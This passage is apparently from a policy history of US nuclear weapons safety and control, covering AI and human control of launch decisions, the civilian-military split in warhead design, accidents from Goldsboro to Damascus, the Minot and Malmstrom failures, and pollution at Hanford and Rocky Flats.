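The difference in wording matters because a person can make the final decision based on a machine's mistake. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI in intelligence and conventional systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. Shanahan adds that people under stress tend to trust machines too much. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision aid might help a president who has only minutes to compare options. However, the president would also have little time to check the aid's advice.

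The rule does not require the human to be a civilian, either. A general acting on Eisenhower's 1959 instructions would have satisfied the US-China statement. The rule prevents machines from making the decision, but a state needs other rules to reserve it for elected leaders.

Several proposals from 2026 try to turn the principle into something an engineer or inspector could apply. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants states to keep AI tools that assist with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. He also wants governments to report regularly to an international group of experts. Physical separation is the most practical of these ideas because it is easier to confirm that two systems have no connection than to prove that complex software will never fail. The removable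 capsule was such an effective safeguard for much the same reason.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command.

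On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated the same day, says it is unclear whether Washington and Beijing have taken any steps to carry out their 2024 statement on human control.

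## Weapon designers as a check on weapon safety

Whether a bomb explodes in a burning aircraft depends on its design, not on rules about who may order its use. In the United States, a civilian agency has been responsible for warhead design since 1947. When the armed forces took over the stockpile in the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories went on designing warheads and judging whether they were safe. But the laboratories could not decide how the services kept a weapon after delivery or make them pay to improve it, and these limits led to many of the safety disputes of the next forty years.

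### The agreements of 1953

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the AEC build weapons, but it set no boundary between the AEC's work and the military's. This became a problem when designers started putting warheads on missiles. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002), a history published by Sandia, describes two agreements that the AEC and DoD reached in early 1953. In January the AEC took responsibility for the warhead, including its nuclear parts, detonators and firing unit. DoD took the missile and the fuze, which determines when the warhead fires. Neither side got clear responsibility for the "adaption kit", which consisted of the arming system, power supply and fittings that connect the warhead to the missile. The Army and Air Force later gave that work to an arsenal and to missile contractors. From 1967, the Navy gave it to the AEC for submarine missiles.

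The second agreement, of 21 March, still shapes the dual-agency system, in which one department designs warheads and another holds and operates them. DoD decides what a weapon must do and whether the finished design is acceptable. The AEC developed and produced the nuclear system to those requirements, as its successors in the Department of Energy do now. The agreement divided the work into six phases, from first concept to quantity production, and the agencies later added a seventh for dismantlement. The agreement also called the two sides' responsibilities "complementary". Loeber thinks this wording mattered a great deal to the AEC, because the prevailing view in DoD was that the military was the buyer and the AEC its contractor.

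The laboratories have the most influence before delivery, when DoD needs them to certify that a warhead meets the requirements. Once a service has accepted the weapon, the designers can only warn and recommend. Refitting it requires money from both departments and takes it out of use for a time.

The designers also depended on the services for information. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a Sandia study from February 1959, apparently by a young physicist, Carl Carlson, who had to get accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it. He recommended that DoD report every accident to the AEC. Carlson called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and did not think it could be absolute while the military wanted its weapons ready for use.

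### Four accidents

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Four of them show which protections worked.

| Accident | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, 24 January 1961 | A B-52's wing broke, and the break-up started the arming sequence of both its bombs | An arming switch on one bomb; on the other, the main battery never started |
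| Palomares, Spain, 17 January 1966 | A B-52 hit its refuelling tanker; the conventional explosive in two of four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium | The design of the nuclear core, which produced no nuclear yield |
| Thule, Greenland, 21 January 1968 | A B-52 caught fire and crashed on sea ice; the explosive in all four bombs detonated | The design of the nuclear core, again |
| Damascus, Arkansas, 19 September 1980 | A dropped wrench socket made a Titan II missile leak fuel; the missile exploded about eight and a half hours later | The warhead, which the Air Force recovered intact |

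The Goldsboro accident came closest to a nuclear explosion. As the aircraft broke up, cords attached to it pulled the safing pins out of the bombs, just as they would have in a deliberate drop. One bomb's parachute opened and its fuzing sequence ran, but its arming switch was still set to "safe". The other fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts it needed to fire.

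Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later analysed the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air and the aircraft's break-up had defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. That switch was not especially reliable, since the same type had failed in other incidents. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation "negligible", citing four separate control mechanisms. They wrongly treated the four as independent, when one event could defeat several of them at once.

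The designers were not always more cautious than the military. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, proposed removing the cords that pulled out the safing pins, because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. A programme to remove the cords had begun by the time of the Goldsboro crash but had not reached the bombs involved.

At Palomares and Thule the conventional explosive detonated in six bombs. None produced a nuclear yield, because the explosive in an implosion bomb must go off at many points simultaneously, which a crash does not cause. But the accidents contaminated both sites. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Spain and 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris from Greenland. Seven airmen died at Palomares and one at Thule. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968 because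 of these accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could respond quickly, according to the Department of Defense.

The Damascus explosion killed one member of the emergency team and injured 21 other Air Force personnel. The failure was in the missile and its maintenance, which were the military's responsibility, while the civilian-designed warhead survived without releasing radioactive material. This is some evidence that the designers' part of the system worked, although a single case cannot establish the probability that a warhead would survive such an explosion.

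### The standards of 1968

The accidents of the 1960s prompted a review of what "safe" should mean. In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, sent the AEC the limits that DoD's handbook still uses: one chance in a billion of a nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each weapon in an accident. For one-point safety, he required that a detonation at any one point in the high explosive have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. The nuclear design itself had to meet this limit, without a removable safing device.

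If each of the roughly 30,000 weapons in the stockpile only just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of a detonation somewhere in normal conditions would have been:

30,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000

That is the chance over the weapons' whole lifetime. If they all served for 20 years, it would be about one in 670,000 per year. This calculation assumes that all 30,000 are equally safe, no single flaw affects many of them, and people handle them as the designers expected. A shared defect could make the real chance much higher.

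The risk from accidents depends on how many weapons are in accidents, not on the size of the stockpile. Suppose that each of the 32 accidents on the Department of Defense list had involved two weapons:

64 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000064, or about 1 in 16,000

This calculation also shows that a clean record proves little. If the chance of a nuclear detonation in each accident had been one in a thousand, a thousand times what the standard allowed, there would still have been about a 94 per cent chance of getting through all 64 exposures without one. The real record is even weaker evidence, because many of the early bombs had no capsule inside and could not have exploded with a nuclear yield. The physicist Ray Kidder was right about the past when he told a congressional committee chairman in 1990, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, that the weapons' nuclear safety record was "perfect",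 but that record could not show that the weapons met the 1968 limits.

### Strong links and weak links

Most weapons in the stockpile in 1968 were older than the standards. Their designers had relied largely on switches that responded to ordinary electrical signals, which damaged wiring in a crashed or burning aircraft could supply. In the mid-1970s a formal review found that in some accident conditions, nobody could predict when any of the weapons might detonate. The engineers could not calculate how unsafe a particular weapon was.

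Sandia's solution, developed by 1972, was enhanced nuclear detonation safety. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by outside experts, explains how it works. A barrier encloses the electrical parts that can fire the warhead and keeps out stray energy. The only ways through are two switches called strong links. An operator's coded signal closes one of them. The other closes only when the weapon experiences the motion of its intended flight. Each should resist an accident in at least 999 cases out of 1,000, so if they fail independently:

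1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A hot enough fire could eventually destroy both strong-link switches. The designers therefore added a weak link, a part the warhead needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature. One example is a plastic capacitor that melts early in a fire. The weapon should no longer work by the time the heat threatens the switches.

The other improvement was insensitive high explosive. Ordinary high explosive could detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needed about 1,200. But the insensitive kind had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound.

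The new electrical system entered the stockpile in 1977, in a version of the B61 bomb. In 1990 just over half of American weapons had it, and only a quarter had insensitive explosive.

### The warning of 1974

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. He reviewed the older weapons and concluded that the government should refit or retire many of them. He and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, met strong resistance inside the laboratory. Some colleagues feared that refits would suggest Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They preferred to wait for new weapons rather than spend research money on old ones.

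Fowler nevertheless put the warning in writing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes his 1974 letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who headed the AEC's weapons branch. The letter was about the safety of "Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile".

Senior officials chose further study and gradual replacement because no weapon had detonated accidentally. Sandia's experts considered this "laissez-faire" and drew up a list of weapons to change or retire. Four needed attention on a "time urgent" basis: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules missile and the Genie rocket. The B28 was the type involved in the Palomares accident. DoD accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the departments did not start modifying weapons until 1984.

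The services had reasons to delay refitting old weapons. Refits took money from new weapons, which were expected to be safer anyway, and DoD policy called for maximum safety only as far as it was "consistent with operational requirements". But replacement programmes often slip, and each delay kept an old bomb on alert longer. The stockpile improvement programme also gave priority to new production, which left less money for refits.

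Two reviews criticised the delay. In 1985 a presidential group under Judge William Clark found the relationship between the two departments sound overall, but was distressed that they had waited until 1984 to act on methods identified in 1973. In 1988 an Energy Department panel under Gordon Moe warned that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident was unacceptably high.

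The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, caused particular concern. Bombers carried it on ground alert, close to their own fuel and to other aircraft taking off and landing. Experts had warned about it repeatedly since 1974. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney took it off the alert bombers in June 1990, after press reports made the problem public. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's tribute to Peurifoy (2019), more than 5,000 people had been briefed, and two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé had appeared, before the last weapons he considered unsafe left alert and the stockpile.

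### The Drell panel

Congress's armed services committees asked for an independent review, and a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported in December 1990. The panel praised the care the services took in handling and guarding the weapons, but was concerned that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade. New three-dimensional computer models showed that the risk of an accidental detonation was greater for some warheads than designers had believed.

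The panel traced much of the delay to how safety reviews were organised. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing joint review groups, and most of their members worked for that service. The Energy Department official who chaired a newer safety committee had to be an active officer. The chair at the time was a one-star admiral, and some committee members had two stars, so pressing a safety objection could have damaged his career. On the civilian side, the Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or held by acting officials for more than three years.

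The panel wanted "red teams" from the departments of defense and energy to look for weaknesses in each weapon, with no members from the team that had designed it. It also wanted laboratory directors to be able to go directly to the two secretaries in exceptional cases. In a dispute, those who wanted to keep a weapon would have to show that it was safe, not just that there was no evidence it was dangerous. This last proposal was probably the most useful, because officials in the 1970s had treated uncertainty as a reason to leave weapons in service.

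The Navy's new W88 warhead for the Trident II missile was a test of that principle. The warheads used ordinary high explosive and were arranged around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. An accident during loading might therefore set off the motor and then the warheads. Designers chose this arrangement in 1983 to preserve the missile's range with eight warheads. Using insensitive explosive would have meant a somewhat lower yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

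In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported Cheney's assurance that the W88 met all current safety standards. The Drell panel thought the data were too limited to judge how well the warhead met those standards, or whether it met them at all. The panel asked for an urgent policy review, including a possible redesign. The Navy kept ordinary explosive in the W88.

Elsewhere the end of the Cold War settled much of the dispute, because the United States retired many of the old weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament organisation, judged in its mid-1990s paper *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, partly through these retirements. It also argued that safety upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. That argument is fair for plutonium contamination, which is costly but limited, but weaker for a nuclear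 detonation near a city, especially when engineers could not calculate the chance of one. The group's preferred remedies, fewer weapons and safer ways of deploying them, were cheaper and often faster than refits; removing the SRAM-A from alert, for example, took only an order from Cheney.

Separating designers from users improved safety, and most of the delay had other causes. Civilian laboratories invented the strong-link system and kept documenting the danger when the services and some laboratory managers would have preferred to wait. But the laboratories had no power to take a weapon off alert, and their parent agencies were too weak or too distracted to press the case. A single department might have acted faster once it was convinced, but fewer people in it would have had a reason to keep raising the problem. The two departments could also act quickly, as they did around 1990 when they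 modified nuclear artillery shells promptly after discovering a serious safety problem.

### What happens now when a laboratory objects

Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986, on the Clark group's recommendation, to settle questions between the Defense and Energy departments. It had three members, two from Defense and one from Energy. Congress later enlarged it to five, with only the head of the NNSA from the Energy side. A Defense under secretary chairs it, but the NNSA's head takes the chair if a majority votes that a subject mainly concerns the Energy Department. The Drell panel's recommendation went further, calling for an Energy chairman for all safety matters.

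The laboratories have a stronger position in the annual assessment, which began in 1995 and became law in 2002. Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons they are responsible for, and say whether any problem would require a nuclear test. Red teams that include experts from the other laboratories challenge their work. The commander of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of defense and energy may add comments, but they must send the reports to the president unchanged, and the president sends them to Congress.

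A director who thinks a weapon is unsafe can therefore send the president an objection that no superior has edited. The law also forbids the president's representatives from punishing or restraining a director for giving an individual view to the president or Congress. But the director cannot withdraw a deployed weapon. The departments, the council or ultimately the president must decide what to do. This procedure would have spared Fowler from having to work his way up from one official to the next in 1974, but it would not have funded the refits.

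### Proposals to move warhead work into the Defense Department

In 2009 President Obama asked his budget office to study moving the nuclear weapons programme from the Energy Department to DoD. The case for a merger is mainly about management. DoD sets the requirements but does not build the warheads, so it can ask for features without bearing their full cost. Under one secretary and one budget, it would have to weigh a safer warhead against a new aircraft. A merger would also end disputes over which department is responsible for a problem.

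Opponents saw the merger as a threat to civilian control. Arms Control Today quoted Hazel O'Leary, a former energy secretary, as saying that the existing arrangement was good policy and a model for other countries. But as in the custody dispute of 1948, nobody was questioning the president's authority over the use of the weapons, and the department taking over would also have had a civilian secretary. The stronger objection is that one department would write the requirements, judge the design and operate the weapon. The Drell panel had already found that reviewers who answered to the service using the weapons had a conflict of interest, and a merger could extend that problem to the laboratories.

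The laboratories stayed in the Energy Department, but complaints about its management continued. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the strategic nuclear forces, concluded that the NNSA had failed as an experiment in governance. Congress had made it semi-autonomous within the Energy Department in 2000, which duplicated staffs and blurred responsibility. The panel also found distrust and poor collaboration between the NNSA and its military customers. It proposed folding the NNSA back into a renamed Department of Energy and Nuclear Security, under a secretary with clear responsibility for the weapons, rather than giving the work to DoD.

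This was the better answer to the problems of the 1970s and 1980s, when the laboratories needed a cabinet secretary who would take their warnings to the secretary of defense as an equal. A merger would have removed that person. Congress did not adopt the reorganisation, and the NNSA remained a semi-autonomous agency. In October 2025, during a lapse in federal funding, it furloughed about 1,400 employees, most of its government staff. The laboratories' scientists work for contractors and were not among them, but the furloughed officials oversee those contractors and represent the civilian side in dealings with DoD.

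## Failures by military and civilian custodians

Since 1967 the armed forces have held almost all finished American warheads, while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its successors have kept the factories and laboratories. Most known military failures have therefore involved guarding and accounting for weapons, and the worst civilian failures have involved radioactive pollution. That makes the two records hard to compare, but official investigators found several of the same causes in both.

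### Six warheads flown from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana before scrapping them. Airmen at Minot should have removed the nuclear warheads first. Each pylon that fitted under a B-52 bomber's wing held six missiles, and a missile with a warhead looked the same from outside as one without.

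The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by a panel of Pentagon advisers, traces the mistake to a change of plan. Minot's munitions staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They corrected the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used each day, so the crews fetched the original pylon, whose six missiles still had their warheads.

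At the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), the Air Force listed five failures in order:

1. On the morning of 29 August, airmen in the weapons storage area did not examine all the pylons there.
2. The crew of the towing trailer began hooking up the pylons while that inspection was still going on.
3. The trailer crew did not check what the missiles contained.
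4. At about 9:25 a.m. the munitions control centre failed to consult a database that would have shown that one pylon was not ready.
5. The next morning the bomber's radar navigator spot-checked only the right-hand pylon, which was the one without warheads.

Senators later heard that a deputy maintenance chief at Minot had noticed that the pylon's number was wrong but did not tell a supervisor, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

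According to a U.S. Air Force timeline, the error lasted a little over 36 hours. Crews opened the storage structures at 8:20 a.m. on 29 August. The next morning, pilots who did not know what they were carrying flew the bomber to Barksdale. Airmen there discovered the warheads between 8:37 and 8:50 that evening.

In October 2007 Major General Richard Newton told reporters that the weapons had been "always secure". Four months later Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell admitted to senators that the loaded bomber at Minot had lacked the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. Newton was right only in that the warheads never left Air Force bases and aircraft.

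Four groups at Minot should have verified, in turn, what the missiles contained. All of them believed that someone had already removed the warheads, and some crew members did not think "verify" meant physically looking. Repeated checks like these, as with the two-person rule, lose much of their value if the people making them share the same mistake.

### How the checks wore away

Newton called the flight an "isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen. In *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis objected that such events may be very rare but are seldom isolated. The Defense Science Board's findings support Lewis. The first inspection of a storage structure should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews routinely hooked up trailers while it was under way. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark pylons without warheads, but by 2007 it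 used a single sheet of paper.

The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews moving a bomber's weapons to check serial numbers and sign a document each time custody changed. It still required this for missile warheads, which regularly travelled off base, whereas bomber weapons normally stayed on it. The AEC's custodians had provided this kind of check in the 1950s, and a separate agency would have had its own reason to insist on a signature.

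Inspectors had missed all these changes. Some of their readiness inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, General Larry Welch, who chaired the board's inquiry, testified that the inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness.

The shortcuts stemmed from a long loss of interest in nuclear work after the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general ran the Air Force's strategic bombers and missiles full-time. By 2007 the most senior officer on the Air Force's headquarters staff who worked mainly on nuclear matters day to day was a colonel. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. Expert panels had warned of the decline in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with little lasting effect.

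About 25 people failed in some duty, according to testimony to the Senate committee. The Air Force removed seven leaders, including Minot's wing commander, and took action against 13 people under military law.

### The Taiwan shipment and the dismissals of 2008

In August 2006 a military supply depot in Utah sent Taiwan four classified nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman III missiles instead of the four helicopter batteries it meant to send. The assemblies contained no nuclear material. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who investigated for Secretary of Defense Robert Gates, found that they spent about 17 months under Taiwanese military control. According to Randolph's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, the United States recovered them in March 2008, after Taiwan reported the mistake.

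The Air Force, which had sent the parts to the depot in March 2005, shared responsibility with the Defense Logistics Agency, which owned the depot and supplies all the services. Gates nevertheless concluded that the shipment was not an isolated occurrence and that the Air Force's attention to nuclear work had declined, according to the text of his statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case*. On 5 June 2008 he announced the resignations of Michael Wynne, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, and General Michael Moseley, its chief of staff. Their successors later disciplined six generals and nine colonels, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Disciplines 15 Senior Officers in Nuclear Nose Cone Fiasco*.

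Gates also appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had also run the AEC and the Department of Energy. Its first report, in September 2008, found an "unambiguous, dramatic and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission, according to Government Executive's *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure* (2008). The panel recommended a single command for nuclear forces, and the Air Force created one in 2009.

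The panel's second report, on the rest of DoD, found "widespread fragmentation" of responsibility in the civilian Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine's *Schlesinger's Second Bite* pointed out that Gates disciplined nobody this time. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but its complaint was fair, because civilian officials had allowed the same decline in their own offices.

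The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticises the task force for drifting from fixing procedures to promoting nuclear weapons. Gates had encouraged this by asking it to strengthen international confidence in the American deterrent as well as improve the handling of the weapons. Raising the mission's prestige would not have restored the signed handover at Minot, although crews who think their work unimportant may well do it carelessly.

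### Cheating at Malmstrom

The Air Force responded to the events of 2007 and 2008 with many more inspections. In January 2014 it announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly tests of how to handle launch orders. According to Burns (2014), *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, four officers whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians" were at the centre of the answer-sharing. They sent answers by text message, including a photograph of a classified answer.

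The cheating ran from November 2011 to November 2013. At the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), officials said that 100 officers had come under suspicion and that investigators had cleared nine. An inquiry into most of the cases confirmed misconduct by 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

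| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Both sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew of the cheating but did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*, so the confirmed cases amounted to about 42 per cent of them.

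The pass mark on the officers' tests was 90 per cent. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said none of the officers had needed help to reach it. They cheated to score 100 because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. Wilson also said the cheating had never put the safety of the force at risk. He may have been right, but the cheating had made the scores unreliable as evidence.

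An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014), led by Welch and Admiral John Harvey, connected this behaviour to the earlier reforms. It found that an "inspection culture" had grown in the Air Force since 2007, and that commanders feared failing an inspection more than losing actual readiness. After each error, headquarters added procedures, which left less time for training and made further errors more likely. Crews still lacked spare parts and trained colleagues. The Navy had a similar cheating case at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where one examination could decide a sailor's career.

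More inspection had not exposed the cheating either. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, which finished collecting information in December 2012, called the force "professional, disciplined". The cheating had been going on for a year by that December. Agents discovered it only because they searched some officers' phones while investigating drug use.

Ten leaders at Malmstrom lost their posts. A later report on the cheating found fault much further up the chain of command, but nobody above the base's missile wing was punished, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*. Investigators said they had found no cheating at the other two missile bases. That finding deserves some caution because, when a reporter asked whether they had asked individual officers there directly, Wilson answered that they had questioned focus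 groups and asked every crew member for any disqualifying information.

### Pollution at Hanford and Rocky Flats

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium by dissolving irradiated uranium fuel in acid, which released radioactive gases. The most dangerous to people nearby was iodine-131. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. A government-funded study in the 1990s, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, estimated that the site had released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 by 1972; the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 released about 15 curies.

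About three-quarters of the radioactive iodine released from Hanford escaped in 1945, when the Army's Manhattan Project ran the site. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could have made the fuel much safer by storing it longer, but the Army wanted plutonium quickly. Releases fell sharply after the war as operators stored the fuel longer.

In December 1949 the AEC deliberately reversed that precaution for one experiment, the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of about 90. The difference was enormous:

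- after 16 days: (1/2)² = 1/4 of the iodine remains
- after 90 days: (1/2)^11.25 ≈ 1/2,400 remains

About 8,000 curies escaped. The government told residents nothing until 1986, when local pressure led the Energy Department to release thousands of pages of old records. Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and officials believe more than a third have leaked.

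At Rocky Flats, near Denver, private contractors made plutonium cores for the AEC from 1952. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist outside the AEC, tested the soil around the plant and found plutonium. Much of it had come from thousands of drums of contaminated oil that had leaked in an open field for years. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which by then belonged to the Energy Department. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

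Being a civilian agency did not resolve the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between producing weapons material and protecting people from it, and the commission largely judged its own performance.

### Fallout and experiments on people

The Atomic Energy Commission tested about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962 and repeatedly assured people downwind that they were safe. In 1953, more than 4,000 sheep belonging to Utah ranchers died after a series of tests. The ranchers sued and lost after government witnesses blamed poor nutrition and other natural causes. In 1982 the judge who had heard the case ruled that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

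The Atomic Energy Commission gave photographic film manufacturers advance information about fallout so they could protect their products, but it gave no such warning to families who drank local milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published estimates of the doses of radioactive iodine that Americans had received from the fallout. One calculation based on those estimates gave about 49,000 additional thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct what people ate and drank decades earlier.

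Military and civilian officials were both responsible for secret experiments on patients. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, generally without telling them what it was. The Manhattan Project began the programme, and the last injection took place under the civilian AEC. In April 1947 an AEC memorandum ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments, not for national security but because they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

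A committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 identified about 4,000 radiation experiments conducted on people between 1944 and 1974. Most of them probably involved small doses of radioactive tracers. The AEC, the armed forces, the Public Health Service and several other agencies all sponsored such experiments, so putting a civilian agency in charge did not guarantee that subjects consented.

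### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for the NNSA. Its planned security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and defaced the outside of the uranium storehouse.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes several failures. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Others heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive did not see the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.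 He then let them wander and take things from their bags.

As at Minot, people had become used to the warning signs. Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out what the faults meant together. When a device failed, they relied on a guard to check in its place, and this temporary substitute could become permanent. Budget cuts had ended nightly patrols inside the site.

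The contracts made this worse. One company ran the cameras and alarms, and another supplied the guards. Federal officials told the inspector general that under the NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment, they could not force the contractor to make repairs. One said he had instructions not to evaluate how contractors did their work. The NNSA based its high ratings for security at Y-12 on the contractors' self-assessments.

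A month after the break-in, a government inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to a later report by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General. Security Magazine reported that the inspector general partly blamed the NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to contractors. The leak closely resembled the cheating at Malmstrom, although these guards were civilians employed by a private company.

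Repairs were slow and expensive. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, describes a later inspector general's report. The report found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system but still lacked the comprehensive method for managing it that the NNSA had ordered.

### The NNSA dismissals of 2025

On 13 February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed NNSA employees who were still on probation, as part of the Trump administration's cuts across the government. The Associated Press put the number at up to 350, or almost a fifth of the agency's federal staff. The department said it was fewer than 50. Some worked at the Pantex plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle warheads. By the end of the next day the NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, had cancelled all but 28 of the dismissals. The agency had trouble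 reaching some of the employees because they had already lost access to their work email.

No accident is known to have followed, but the episode exposed a weakness that the armed forces did not share, because the cuts covered civilian employees and not uniformed personnel. It was also a failure by the civilians above the agency, like the neglect Schlesinger's panel found in the secretary of defense's office.

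### Perrow, the high-reliability school and Sagan

Investigators usually explain such failures individually, but the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Additional safety devices may not help, because they add complexity and can hide faults.

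Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, all of which did dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff could act on a problem at once. These organisations also learned from their mistakes.

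The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered these forces a hard case for Perrow, because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. If the high-reliability school was right, the forces' records should have shown few close calls and steady learning.

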